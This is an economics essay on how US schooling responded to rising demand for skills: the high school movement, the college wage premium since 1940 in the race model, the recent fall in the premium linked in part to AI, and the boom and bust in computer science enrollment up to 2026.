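By 1928, 45 percent of young people in Idaho were graduating from high school, compared with 25 percent in New Jersey. The leading states were mostly rich farming states in the West and on the prairies. They had valuable land to tax, and the wealth was spread fairly evenly. Goldin argues that this made it easier to win a vote for a school. Where incomes varied widely, poorer voters might not want to pay for a public school, and richer voters could send their children to private schools. People in towns with a shared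 religion and background also found it easier to agree on what to teach.

Factory jobs drew teenagers away from high school. A teenager in New Jersey could earn a wage at 14, so attending even a free school meant giving up pay. In the 230 cities, attendance among 16- and 17-year-olds was lower where more people worked in manufacturing, especially in semiskilled jobs and in textiles and clothing. Similarly, in states where manufacturing employed more than about a third of workers, higher factory wages were associated with lower graduation rates.

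The Great Depression then removed many of those jobs. Between 1928 and 1938, graduation rates rose by about 30 percentage points in Delaware, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania, where unemployment was high. Federal industry codes that barred employers from hiring young people in manufacturing may have contributed. During the Second World War, teenagers in New England and on the Pacific coast left school for civilian jobs. These opposite shifts in enrollment are good evidence that the wages teenagers gave up by staying in school affected their decisions.

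Compulsory schooling laws contributed less to the growth in high school enrollment than their timing suggests. Every state had one by 1918, but few of them required high school. Under the most common law of the 1920s, children had to attend from age 7 to 16, but a 14-year-old with six years of schooling could leave for a job, and anyone who had finished eight years could leave without one. Between 1925 and 1934, only two states' laws would have forced teenagers into high school. Goldin and Katz compared enrollment across states as their laws changed between 1910 and 1939 and found a positive but modest effect. Even that estimate may be too high, since states may have tightened their laws when schooling was already growing for other reasons. The free tuition laws may have done more, because they removed a cost for families who already wanted to send their children.

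### How long it took

If demand for skills rose around 1890, the high school graduation rate took about 45 years to reach 50% outside the South and about 50 years nationally. The workforce took longer to change because most workers had left school before high schools expanded.

The share of American workers with high school diplomas reached half in about 1965, according to both the earlier cohort arithmetic and census figures for men in the labor force. The arithmetic assumes 40-year careers, a constant workforce and no one finishing high school later in life, so the share of workers with diplomas equals the average graduation rate over the previous 40 years. It uses graduation rates of 6 percent in 1900, 9 percent in 1910, 30 percent in 1930, 51 percent in 1940 and 65 percent in 1960, with straight lines between them and a constant rate after 1960. The result is 22 percent of workers with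 diplomas in 1940 and 55 percent in 1970, compared with 23 and 55 percent in the census. The match is partly luck, because census answers overstate schooling.

So half of workers had high school diplomas about 75 years after demand rose and 55 years after enrollment took off. Even if schools had graduated half of every class from 1910 on, the share of workers with diplomas would not have reached half until 1950. The slow growth of schooling therefore accounts for about 15 of the 55 years, and the length of a working life accounts for the other 40.

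Pay responded much sooner. Men's office pay fell from 1.7 times production pay just before the First World War to about 1.1 times by the late 1920s. Goldin attributes most of the fall to the supply of educated workers, which grew about 16 percent between 1890 and 1910 and 40 percent in the next ten years. Other explanations fit less well. The war raised unskilled wages everywhere, but the pay gap between skilled and unskilled factory workers had returned to its old level by 1926, while the office gap had not. Immigration limits came too late and affected too small a share of workers to explain much of the fall. New office machines cannot explain most of it either, because typists, whose equipment had hardly changed since 1895, lost about as much of their pay advantage as bookkeepers, whom adding machines had affected more.

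The number of high school graduates grew fastest in 1920–35, but most of the fall in office workers' relative pay came earlier, and the pay gap then held roughly steady until the 1940s. One possible reason is that employers found more uses for graduates as they became cheaper to hire. By the 1920s, makers of electrical machinery, refined oil and other products of new industries had begun to hire them for manual jobs. If so, schools can ease a shortage within 10 or 15 years, provided that the jobs in short supply are a small part of the economy, as clerical jobs were.

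### Who gained

The national averages don't show which children benefited. In April 2026, Doxey and colleagues published the most detailed test so far, using a new record of when nearly every American town with a high school got its first one. They linked children in the census to their own records as adults, then compared those who grew up within half a mile of a town with a high school to those born in the same year and living in the same county, but more than three miles from such a town. A school that opened when someone was 25 could not have affected that person's schooling, so a difference between the two groups among people that old would point to some other cause. The study found little sign of such a difference.

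About 20 years after a high school opened, attendance among 17- and 18-year-olds in its town was 10 percentage points, or about 28 percent, higher. Women gained the most at work. Those who grew up near a high school were about five percentage points more likely to be in the labor force in their twenties, and more of them were clerks or teachers. The advantage shrank in their thirties, when many had married and some employers refused to keep married women. Men also moved into better jobs, but they were not more likely to work.

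Doxey and colleagues claim that access to high schools explains about a third of the rise in young women's participation in the labor force between 1870 and 1930, which is a generous estimate. Participation rose 17 points, and the share of the study's population living near a high school rose 55 points. Multiplying the measured five-point effect by 55 percent gives a little under three points, or about 16 percent of the rise. To reach 30 percent, they assume that participation kept growing in step with attendance as the schools expanded. That may be right, because most schools were small when they opened, but they did not measure it directly.

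Doxey and colleagues estimate that high schools widened the attendance gap between Black and white teenagers by about three percentage points, and the gap between richer and poorer teenagers by about two and a half. Attendance among Black children did not change when a high school opened nearby. Most Black families lived in the South, where schools were segregated and few communities built a high school for Black students. Among non-Black children, attendance rose about twice as much for those whose fathers had better-paid jobs as for those whose fathers earned less. For boys, it rose seven to eight points in the first group and about three in the second. Even a free school cost a poor family a teenager's wages, and poorer children were often less prepared.

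These results cover schools that opened before 1909 and exclude the largest cities, so they describe the first stage of the movement better than the boom of the 1920s and 1930s. They also bear on the worry that training program graduates only take jobs from other people. Young adults who grew up three to five miles from a new high school, and so rarely attended it, were not worse off in the labor market. The economy was adding office jobs fast enough to hire the graduates without pushing out their neighbors.

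### Which conditions could return

High schools of the 1920s taught skills that stayed useful. A girl who learned to type in 1915 could expect to use it for her whole career. Even then, a narrower skill could become worthless. Many elementary schools in the early 1900s taught children to add long columns of figures in their heads because employers paid well for it, but adding machines later made the skill unnecessary. General schooling was safer because it let people change jobs as technology changed, and Goldin gives this as the reason it suited the United States better than European apprenticeships. A similar response to AI would need a general skill that remains valuable for decades. Writing, mathematics and judgment are plausible candidates, but the weak hiring of young people for office jobs that depend on textbook knowledge is a reason for doubt.

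The United States can't repeat the jump in teenage enrollment. In 1910 more than four in five teenagers were outside high school, so schools had a huge group of young people to teach for the first time. By 1960 about 90 percent were enrolled. Any further increase in schooling has to come from college students, who are older, or from adults, who have wages and families to consider.

Scarce jobs could again keep young people in school, but the effect might be weaker this time. The factory jobs that disappeared in the 1930s were an alternative to studying, whereas students often pursue degrees to get the entry-level office jobs that employers have cut back since 2022. Losing those office jobs reduces the wages students give up by staying in school, but it also reduces the payoff from a degree.

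Schools would be quicker to start now because the accreditation rules, buildings and taxing powers that took 20 years to set up after 1890 already exist, and a new course can reach teenagers through schools they already attend. But employers then wanted much the same skills for 50 years, long enough for thousands of districts to notice the pay gap and act on it. AI may change the skills employers want sooner than that.

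## The expansion of college and the college wage premium since 1940

The college wage premium is the percentage by which college graduates' pay exceeds that of high school graduates. It is a rough measure of whether the supply of graduates has kept up with employers' demand, rising when demand grows faster and falling when supply does. In the United States, the premium fell in the 1940s and again in the 1970s, nearly doubled between 1980 and 2000, and then barely changed for two decades. It has fallen since 2022, and growth in demand for graduates seems to have stalled.

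The share of Americans who finished a four-year degree rose from about 4 percent of those born in 1900 to 24 percent of those born in 1950, according to Gross in *The Education Factor*, a review of Goldin and Katz's book on the race between education and technology.

Goldin and Katz counted college graduates and half of the people with some college as skilled workers, and everyone else as unskilled. They fitted the race model to 47 years of data between 1914 and 2005, assuming that demand for skill grew smoothly except for a speed-up after 1959 and a slowdown after 1992. In their preferred version, a 10 percent rise in the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers lowers graduates' relative pay by about 6.1 percent, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/0.61, or 1.64.

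The table's growth figures are annual changes in logarithms times 100, which are close to percentages. The last column shows Goldin and Katz's pay gap converted into an ordinary percentage.

| Period | Growth in relative supply | Growth in relative demand | Change in relative pay | Premium at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915–40 | 3.19 | 2.27 | −0.56 | 65% |
| 1940–50 | 2.35 | −0.69 | −1.86 | 37% |
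| 1950–60 | 2.91 | 4.28 | 0.83 | 49% |
| 1960–70 | 2.55 | 3.69 | 0.69 | 59% |
| 1970–80 | 4.99 | 3.77 | −0.74 | 48% |
| 1980–90 | 2.53 | 5.01 | 1.51 | 72% |
| 1990–2005 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 0.50 | 86% |

In 1915 the college wage premium was about 89 percent, judging from Iowa's census, so it ended the century roughly where it began. Over the 90 years from 1915, the supply of college-educated workers and the demand for them both grew a little over 2.8 percent a year.

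Goldin and Katz inferred the demand column from the pay figures, so the table alone can't confirm the model. Better evidence is that a fairly smooth demand trend, combined with the actual supply figures, reproduces most of the rises and falls in pay. The same σ also roughly fits the high school era. Between 1890 and 1910, the number of high school graduates relative to other workers grew 1.57 percent a year, and the pay advantage of white-collar workers was steady. Between 1910 and 1930, that growth rose to 4.49 percent a year. The model predicts that the pay advantage would fall by 36 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm), and it fell by 26.

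Economists' estimates of the premium differ because they compare different groups. The Cleveland Fed compares everyone who has a bachelor's degree with everyone who doesn't and gets about 90 percent for recent years. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) compares people who stopped at a bachelor's degree with people who stopped at high school and gets 71 percent for 2023. Changes within one series are therefore more informative than differences in level between series.

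### From the GI Bill to the glut of the 1970s

The GI Bill, which Congress passed in June 1944, paid tuition and a living allowance to veterans who went to college or into training. About 2.2 million veterans of the Second World War used it for college, and by 1947 they were nearly half of all students. Total enrollment rose from about 1.5 million before the war to 2.3 million in 1947. Colleges could respond within three years because they already had campuses and courses, accepted crowded classrooms, and housed students in surplus military buildings.

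Some of these veterans would have gone to college anyway, since the war had interrupted their schooling. Marcus Stanley estimated in *College Education and the Midcentury GI Bills* (2003) that the benefits for veterans of the Second World War and Korea together raised college attainment among men born between 1921 and 1933 by 15 to 20 percent. The gains went mostly to veterans from better-off families.

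The college wage premium fell from 65 to 37 percent in the 1940s. The GI Bill probably explains little of this fall, because the relative supply of skilled workers grew more slowly in that decade than over the previous 25 years. Goldin and Katz attribute about 14 of the 18.5 log points of the decline to temporary conditions, including the after-effects of wartime wage policy, strong industrial unions and a boom in demand for factory workers. Part of the fall reversed in the 1950s.

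College enrollment then rose from 3.6 million in 1959 to 11.6 million in 1979 as the baby boom generation reached college age and states opened new campuses and community colleges. Draft deferments during the Vietnam War gave young men another reason to enroll. In the 1970s the relative supply of skilled workers grew 5 percent a year, the fastest of any decade in the table, and the premium fell from 59 to 48 percent even though demand was still growing at a healthy rate. Unions also helped lower the premium by raising the wages of workers without degrees, since many had contracts that raised pay in line with inflation and with the faster productivity growth of earlier years.

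Many people thought the fall in the premium was permanent. The economist Richard Freeman published *The Overeducated American* in 1976. The share of men in their late twenties with degrees fell after that year and did not recover until about 2000. The end of the draft caused some of the decline, and weak pay for graduates probably contributed. The premium started rising again around 1980, as fewer graduates entered the job market.

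### The surge after 1980

Between 1980 and 2005, relative demand for skilled workers grew 3.48 percent a year and relative supply 2.00 percent. Under the race model, graduates' relative pay therefore grew about 0.9 percent a year, since (3.48 − 2.00)/1.64 = 0.90. Over 25 years that adds up to nearly 23 log points, enough to raise the premium from 48 to 86 percent.

Demand grew slightly faster between 1960 and 1980, at 3.73 percent a year, than it did after 1980, but supply grew 3.77 percent a year and the premium ended where it started. If supply had kept growing at 3.77 percent after 1980, the premium would have fallen by about 0.2 percent a year in the model, or (3.48 − 3.77)/1.64. It would have been about 41 percent in 2005, less than half its actual level. Goldin and Katz conclude that the slowdown in education was the main reason the premium rose. Immigration, which added many workers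 without degrees, accounted for only 2.4 log points of the 23-point rise.

Sustaining the 1960–80 growth in the supply of college-educated workers would have been difficult, because that growth depended on an unusually large generation entering the workforce. The estimated importance of supply also depends on the years compared. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, his slides for the August 2025 Jackson Hole conference, Katz compared the period after 1980 with 1939–79 instead and attributed about three-quarters of the change to slower supply growth and a quarter to faster demand growth.

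### Why the extra graduates took so long to arrive

Young people responded to the rising premium fairly quickly. Federal education statistics show that the share of new high school graduates who went straight to college rose from 49 percent in 1980 to 60 percent in 1990. But the share of 25-to-29-year-olds with a bachelor's degree rose only from 22.5 percent in 1980 to 24.7 percent in 1995. It reached 29 percent in 2000, when the premium was already close to its peak, then 32 percent in 2010 and 39 percent in 2020.

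The rise in pay therefore took 40 years to add 17 percentage points to the share of young adults with degrees, whereas high schools outside the South had added 30 points in 15 years. The share did not clearly increase for about the first 15 years. About seven of those years were unavoidable, since someone who was 18 in 1980 did not turn 25 until 1987, but the other eight remain to be explained.

Dropping out is a large part of it. In *Why Have College Completion Rates Declined?* (2010), John Bound, Michael Lovenheim and Sarah Turner followed the high school classes of 1972 and 1992 for eight years. Among those who went to college, the share who finished a bachelor's degree fell from 50.5 to 45.9 percent. The decline was worst among men at less selective public universities and students who started at community colleges. Students' weaker preparation explained some of the decline, but the colleges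 they attended, and how much money those colleges had available per student, explained more.

State funding matters because public colleges charge students less than it costs to teach them. Each extra student therefore needs a subsidy, and if the state doesn't provide it, the college has to spend less per student or turn people away. A high college wage premium doesn't directly change a state's budget. In earlier work, Bound and Turner found that states with unusually large generations of young people spent less on each student and produced fewer degrees relative to the size of the generation.

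Rising prices also reduced what students gained from a degree. A four-year degree cost 40 percent more in 2022–23 than in 2000–01, according to McKay's Minneapolis Fed article *What happened to the college wage premium?* (2025), and the premium barely changed over that period. Gross, writing in the first decade after the surge, thought that education must have stagnated despite high returns for deep social and cultural reasons. That may be true, but the enrollment figures suggest that many young people did see the payoff and then failed to finish.

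### What the race model leaves out

Critics of the race model object that it treats the workforce as two groups and technology as steadily favoring one of them. In *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002), David Card and John DiNardo pointed out that wage inequality stabilized in the 1990s even though computers kept improving. They also argued that technology could not easily explain why women's pay had gained on men's, or why the premium rose much more for young workers than for older ones.

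The model can fit the age pattern if employers don't treat 25-year-old and 55-year-old graduates as interchangeable. The slowdown in college completion reduced the supply of young graduates first, so their pay should have risen first. Card and Thomas Lemieux built this age distinction into the model in 2001, and Bengali and colleagues have since extended it to 16 groups by age and sex. The timing in the 1990s is harder to explain. Goldin and Katz argued that demand remained strong for people with postgraduate degrees or degrees from selective colleges but weakened for other graduates, so a single skilled group no longer described graduates well.

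Unions and minimum wages affect pay without changing anyone's skills. Equitable Growth's *A college degree is not the solution to U.S. wage inequality* makes this objection to the race model and adds that the relative power of workers and employers also matters. Goldin and Katz had partly accepted the objection, since they thought the 5 percent growth in demand they inferred for the 1980s might include the effects of weaker unions and a minimum wage eroded by inflation. Katz's 2025 slides cite work by Jonathan Vogel that adds the minimum wage to the model and finds a smaller slowdown in demand after 1990. If these institutions caused part of the surge in the college premium, expanding college faster would have prevented less of it than the calculation for 1980–2005 suggests.

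Daron Acemoglu and David Autor argue that models of the college wage premium should start from tasks. In the standard model, technology makes college graduates, less-educated workers or both more productive, so the model has trouble explaining why some workers' pay fell outright. Real earnings of men with only a high school diploma have mostly drifted down since 1980, according to Bengali and colleagues. In a task model, a machine can take over work that a group used to do, which can lower that group's pay. The task model suits AI better, because AI can take over some tasks of a graduate job and leave others.

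Economists also disagree about σ. In the Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025), Baris Kaymak and Alex Cline use a value of 5, which assumes that employers can swap graduates and other workers quite easily. They calculate that if σ were 1.5, graduates' productivity relative to other workers must have risen to 48 times its 1963 level, and national output should be about six times its actual size unless other workers became drastically less productive. With σ at 5, graduates' relative productivity only doubled.

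The choice of σ affects how much of the 1980s turnaround in graduates' relative pay can be explained by slower growth in their supply. Supply growth fell from 3.77 percent a year in 1960–80 to 2.00 percent in 1980–2005. With σ at 1.64, that slowdown would raise the growth of graduates' relative pay by about 1.1 percentage points a year, more than the whole turnaround of 0.9 points. With σ at 5, it would add only 0.35 points, a little over a third of the turnaround. Employers may find it hard to replace graduates in a given year but easier over decades, as they redesign jobs. If so, the low value better describes the effect of a shortage while colleges catch up, and the high value better describes the long-run effect.

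### The flat years after 2000

McKay's figures, which come from Bengali and colleagues, show that the college wage premium rose from 39 percent in 1980 to 79 percent in 2000 and was slightly lower in 2023. The share of the labor force aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree continued to grow, from 31 percent in 2000 to 45 percent in January 2025. But the supply of graduates had also been growing while the premium was rising, so growth in supply can't by itself explain why the rise stopped.

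Bengali and colleagues let demand growth and σ change over time, and they attribute the flattening of the premium mainly to a slower shift of technology in graduates' favor and to employers' greater ability to substitute workers without degrees. A version of their model based only on data up to the late 1990s predicts a much higher premium in 2023 than workers received. The flexible version fits well, but a good fit is less impressive when more things can change to match a single series. It also doesn't explain why the shift in technology slowed.

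Job advertisements are consistent with the fall in demand for graduates. The ratio of online postings that required a degree to those that did not fell from 1.2 in 2010 to 0.6 in 2020. Some of the drop may have occurred because low-wage employers moved their advertising online, and some because employers dropped degree requirements for jobs that graduates still get.

Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand offered a different account in 2016. They argued that demand for cognitive work rose until about 2000 and then fell, so many graduates took jobs that people without degrees used to hold. Those graduates in turn pushed less-educated workers into lower-skilled jobs or out of work. On this account, the premium can stay flat while both groups do worse, because it measures only the gap between their wages.

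Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, offer a more hopeful explanation. Using text data on new technologies, they find that a technology needs highly skilled workers when it is new and fewer of them as it ages. Inventors created new technologies faster from the 1970s, and the pace tapered off in the 2000s. A model with these features produces a 32 percent rise in the premium that begins to reverse in the 2010s. Some economists doubt that the price of skill moved much at all. *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth* attributes the swings in the premium since 1940 mostly to changes in how productive each generation of workers was.

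None of these explanations depends on AI, and the wage premium began to flatten two decades before ChatGPT. Graduates' advantage in finding jobs had also been shrinking for years. The Cleveland Fed's *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (2026) reports that young graduates and young people with only a high school diploma now find work at roughly the same rate, and the timing suggests that AI is not the main cause.

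### The fall since 2022

José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín estimate that the college wage premium fell from about 87 percent in 2022 to about 78 percent in 2026 (0.626 to 0.575 in logarithms), according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). This nine-point fall in four years is fast compared with the 13-point fall by 2042 that Cleveland Fed economists projected in 2025, using a different series.

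Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín calculate that relative demand for graduates has shrunk, which they call the first sustained decline in a series that goes back to 1914. The qualifier "sustained" is needed because Goldin and Katz's figure for the 1940s is also negative. The size of the recent decline is uncertain because it depends on how fast supply grew. Relative pay fell about 1.3 log points a year, and with σ at 1.64 that means demand grew about 2.1 percentage points a year more slowly than supply. If supply grew at its 1990–2005 rate of 1.65 percent, demand shrank by about half a percent a year. If supply grew 2.1 percent, demand did not change.

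They link about 28 percent of the fall in the premium to AI. Between 2022 and 2026, wages grew about 8.6 log points less in occupations fully exposed to AI than in those with no exposure. Graduates work disproportionately in exposed occupations. The 28 percent implies that their average exposure score is about 0.17 higher than that of other workers, since 0.17 × 8.6 is about 1.4 of the 5.1 log points lost. The estimate describes a correlation, and even taken at face value it leaves nearly three-quarters of the fall to other causes. The Marginal Revolution post expresses doubt that AI is driving the change. Katz listed remote work, tight labor markets and inflation alongside AI as possible reasons why pay has departed from the model's predictions since the pandemic.

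Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, looked for AI's effect within occupations by comparing American workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed quarter, before and after November 2022. The extra pay associated with each year of schooling, initially 7.5 log points, fell by 0.55 log points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Four years of college would therefore add about 2.2 log points less to pay than before. The extra pay for a year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years into their careers and fell by 0.12 for people 25 years in.

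The proposed explanation is that AI makes codified knowledge less scarce and tacit judgment more valuable, although some of older workers' experience also loses value because it was specific to the old way of working. The timing supports this explanation, since the change appeared in the first year after ChatGPT's release, and a test that placed the break at the start of the pandemic instead found no change. But employers have also hired fewer beginners in exposed jobs, so part of the change may come from a different mix of workers in those jobs.

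Other studies disagree about whether AI has affected pay or jobs. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of AI exposure was associated with wages 4.9 percent lower, starting wages almost 11 percent lower, and no detectable change in employment. The ADP payroll records showed the opposite pattern among young workers, and the two results can't both describe the typical employer. If the payroll result is closer to the truth, the college wage premium is a late sign of AI's effects. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Labor Day 2025 The Great Crash of the Economists* (2025) criticizes the race model on these grounds, arguing that employers usually respond to hard times by cutting hiring rather than pay.

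The premium also can fail to reflect harm to both graduates and workers without degrees. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that the employment decline in AI-exposed occupations is concentrated among young workers without degrees, who are common in office support jobs. About 37 percent of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations have no bachelor's degree. Unemployment among graduates in the more exposed occupations also rose, by about half a percentage point. In early 2026, 41.5 percent of recent graduates were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree, according to the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026).

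### Whether more college is still the answer

For a century Americans responded to new technology by getting more schooling, and Goldin and Katz's estimates suggest this was usually the right choice. Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (2026) discusses why AI might break the pattern. In one recent experiment, highly educated people did much better than others on a workplace problem, but their lead shrank substantially when everyone could use AI.

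College can still be a good choice even with a falling premium. Graduates still earn about 78 percent more, and McKay cites estimates of average lifetime earnings of $2.8 million with a bachelor's degree and $1.6 million with a high school diploma, though part of that difference reflects who goes to college. The case for expanding college is weaker because it rested on demand for graduates growing faster than supply. If demand has stopped growing, each additional graduate pushes the premium down. That would narrow the pay gap but leave more people with degrees that cost as much and return less. The Cleveland Fed economists think the push for higher education may be less justified if technology no longer favors graduates.

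The 1970s are a reason not to cut back on college too quickly. The premium fell for a decade then too, fewer students chose college, and a long shortage of graduates followed. Hassan and colleagues' results also suggest that a new technology first raises demand for skilled people, so AI could still increase the premium. A student who enrolls in 2026 will graduate around 2030 and may work until the 2070s. If the recent decline continued for those four years, the premium would be about 69 percent at graduation, still higher than in 1970. The premium over the following 40 years matters far more to the student, and it is hard to predict from four years of data.

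There is better evidence on what to teach than on how many people to enroll. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes a future in which AI tools allow more people, with appropriate training, to work in fields such as health care and law. Some of that training could be shorter than a degree. The rising return to early experience is a reason to offer paid placements and apprenticeships, though these depend on employers, who have been hiring fewer beginners. Colleges can add supervised work to existing degrees without knowing whether the country needs more graduates, and they would lose relatively little if the college wage premium recovered.

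## Computer science degrees, 2008–2026

Students can change fields much faster than a country can change how many people it sends to college, and computer science is a good recent example. American colleges awarded nearly three times as many computing degrees in 2020–21 as in 2008–09. Technology companies cut back hiring in 2022, and in fall 2025 computing enrollment at four-year colleges was 8 percent lower than a year earlier. But students who had already enrolled kept graduating. A group of mostly research universities awarded a record number of computer science degrees in 2025, about three years into a slump in young developers' employment.

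### The boom and the turn

The federal education statistics agency, NCES (2022), counted 37,992 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences in 2008–09 and 104,874 in 2020–21, growth of almost 9 percent a year. The number of master's degrees tripled over the same period. The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects enrollment records from nearly all American universities, counted 112,720 bachelor's graduates in 2022–23, and its counts run slightly lower than the government's. Ovide and Van Dam (2026), in *The hottest college major hit a wall* in the Washington Post, reported a larger rise, about fivefold from 2008 to 2024, probably because they used a narrower category of degrees.

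Computer science enrollment at four-year colleges then fell 8.1 percent, or about 54,000 students, in fall 2025. Ovide and Van Dam report that no major discipline had lost so many students in one year since at least 2020. The table shows changes from the same term a year earlier and adds figures from the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) and the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

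| Term | Four-year colleges | Two-year colleges | Graduate programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | −8.1% | – | −14.0% |
| Spring 2026 | −8.4% | −11.2% | – |
| Fall 2026 (preliminary) | −12.4% | −12.3% | −10.4% |

The fall 2026 figures could change, because only about 46 percent of institutions had reported by late October (Palmer and Knott, 2026, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*). If the final count in January matches them, computing enrollment at four-year colleges will be about a fifth lower than in fall 2024. Undergraduate enrollment as a whole rose 0.6 percent in fall 2026, and enrollment in health majors at four-year colleges rose 6.2 percent, so students weren't leaving college in general.

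The Computing Research Association's annual survey of university computing departments shows how slowly a change in students' choices reaches the job market. In 83 departments, mostly at research universities, the number of new computer science majors fell 12.9 percent in 2025. Total enrollment fell only 4.1 percent, since most students had chosen the major in earlier years. Degrees rose 12.8 percent to a record 32,266, because most of the graduates had entered about four years before. These departments expected to award slightly more degrees the following year.

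### Where the students went

Many students seem to have moved to engineering. Engineering enrollment rose 7.3 percent in fall 2025, with mechanical up 11 percent and electrical up 14 percent. Wilkie-Rogers (2026), in *Computer Science Has Hit Its High Water Mark*, found a similar shift in the online profiles that the workforce data company Revelio Labs collects. Mechanical and industrial engineering made up about 3 percent of student profiles for years but reach nearly 7 percent in the class of 2029. Computer science peaks at nearly 11 percent in the class of 2026, and finance has since passed it.

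Relabeling explains part of the decline, but probably not most of it. In 2020 the federal classification of college programs gave data science and data analytics their own categories, outside computer science. Those majors had a few hundred students then and more than 35,000 in fall 2025. If they had grown by the same number each year, they would have added about 7,000 students in 2025, or 13 percent of the 54,000 that computing lost. Even if half of the 35,000 had arrived in 2025, and all of them would otherwise have majored in computing, they would explain only about a third of the loss.

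New AI majors are harder to account for because national statistics may count only some of them as computer science. Carnegie Mellon University started the first AI bachelor's degree in 2018, and dozens of universities have followed, according to Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*. MIT's AI major, which began in 2022 and builds on ordinary computer science, is already the university's second most popular. Computer science enrollment across the University of California fell 6 percent in 2025, growing only at San Diego, the one campus with a dedicated AI major. That could mean students still want the subject under a more promising name, though one campus is weak evidence.

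### The cobweb model

Economists use the cobweb model, which Richard Freeman applied to engineers in the 1970s, to explain why fields like computing swing between shortage and glut. In the model, students choose a major based on what its graduates earn today, then graduate together four years later into a market that their own numbers have changed.

Suppose 60,000 people graduate in a field each year and start at a salary of $80,000. Every extra 1,000 graduates lowers starting pay by $500, and every extra $1,000 in pay attracts 1,600 more students. Then a new technology makes employers willing to pay $10,000 more for the same number of graduates.

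| Years after the jump in demand | New graduates | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | $90,000 |
| 4 | 76,000 | $82,000 |
| 8 | 63,200 | $88,400 |
| 12 | 73,400 | $83,300 |

The students who enrolled because graduates earned $90,000 end up earning $82,000. That lower pay discourages enrollment, so the next group is smaller and graduates into a shortage. Each swing here is 80 percent as large as the one before, so the market eventually settles at about 68,900 graduates and a salary of $85,600. If each extra $1,000 attracted more than 2,000 students instead of 1,600, the swings would grow.

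The dot-com boom and bust fits the model's timing well. Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?* traces the renewed interest in computing to the arrival of the web in the mid-1990s. Technology stocks peaked in March 2000, but computing degrees rose another 57 percent, from 37,788 in 1999–2000 to 59,488 in 2003–04. The last students to enroll before the crash became obvious graduated in 2003–04. Degrees then fell 36 percent over the next five years.

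The model does worse at predicting how long the cycles last. With a four-year delay, degrees should peak every eight years, but computing degrees peaked in 1985–86 and 2003–04 and will probably peak again around 2026. After the dot-com bust, they took 11 years to return to their earlier level. The delay seems to explain why graduates arrive late, but the large swings seem to come from new technologies and downturns in hiring.

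Students also can't always choose the major they want. Eric Roberts, a Stanford computer scientist who has written a history of these cycles, blames much of the 1980s decline on departments that ran short of instructors and restricted entry to the major.

Later studies of engineers found that people consider their longer-term prospects, not just current pay, and respond mostly to lasting changes in demand. In the example, students who could foresee the effect of everyone else's choice would have settled on 68,900 places immediately. Real students probably fall somewhere between these students and those who look only at current pay.

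### How colleges respond

The best evidence on whether colleges produce more graduates in the fields employers want comes from Conzelmann and colleagues. They started with about 153 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2017, kept those that required a bachelor's degree, and linked them to the places where each college's alumni live. Demand for a chemistry program in Baltimore, for example, might depend on employers in Baltimore, Washington and New York.

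A good program can also attract employers, so demand can look like the cause of the program's growth when it is partly the result. Conzelmann and colleagues dealt with this by combining national changes in each industry with where that industry was initially concentrated. When chemistry employers expand nationally, demand rises most for colleges whose graduates go to regions where those employers were concentrated, regardless of what the colleges do.

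The elasticity of about 1.3 means that if demand for a program's graduates rises 10 percent more than demand for other graduates, the number of degrees the program awards rises about 13 percent relative to other programs. The response grows with time but eventually levels off.

The 13 percent increase applies to each year's graduates, who are a small part of the workforce, so colleges fill a shortage more slowly than the figure suggests. Suppose a field has 1,000 workers and 40 new graduates a year, and employers want 100 more workers. Awarding 13 percent more degrees adds about five people a year, so filling the gap that way would take nearly 20 years. To fill it sooner, employers would have to hire most of those workers from other fields.

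Colleges also expanded in ways that could lower quality. They used more instructors off the tenure track but barely added course sections, which suggests larger classes. The University of Michigan grew from 748 computer science majors in fall 2013 to 2,503 in fall 2023. One core course had nearly 1,200 students in early 2024, and its assistants had to limit each student to five minutes of help, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026).

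In the years that Conzelmann and colleagues studied, less selective colleges responded much more than selective ones, possibly because they had more empty places. The most expensive third of fields to teach did not respond at all. This matters now that students are moving to engineering, which needs laboratories. Michael Leamy, who used to teach mechanical engineering at Georgia Tech, told Ovide and Van Dam that the university ran its labs from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. to fit everyone in and was still short of equipment.

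Colleges are slowest to adjust their buildings and permanent staff. Dartmouth College conceived a $200 million expansion for computer science in 2018 and opened it in 2022, a year after the number of majors peaked. By 2026 the number was down 19 percent. Several departments told MarketWatch that they rushed to hire around 2023 and now have too many instructors. Colleges can let temporary instructors go, but with tenured staff "you're kind of stuck," says Brian Rosenberg, a former president of Macalester College.

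Lower enrollment has some benefits for the students who remain. Enrollment in computer science courses at Williams College fell from 881 in 2024 to 645 in 2026, and the department now turns fewer students away from introductory courses.

### What the courses teach

Even a well-timed choice of major helps less if the courses are out of date. In *The Education-Innovation Gap* (2022), Barbara Biasi and Song Ma compared the text of 1.7 million course syllabi with 20 million academic articles to measure how closely each syllabus resembled older research relative to recent research. Some courses were much more current than others. Selective and well-funded colleges taught newer material, and so did instructors who were active researchers. Courses moved closer to current research when a new instructor took over but changed little while the same person taught them.

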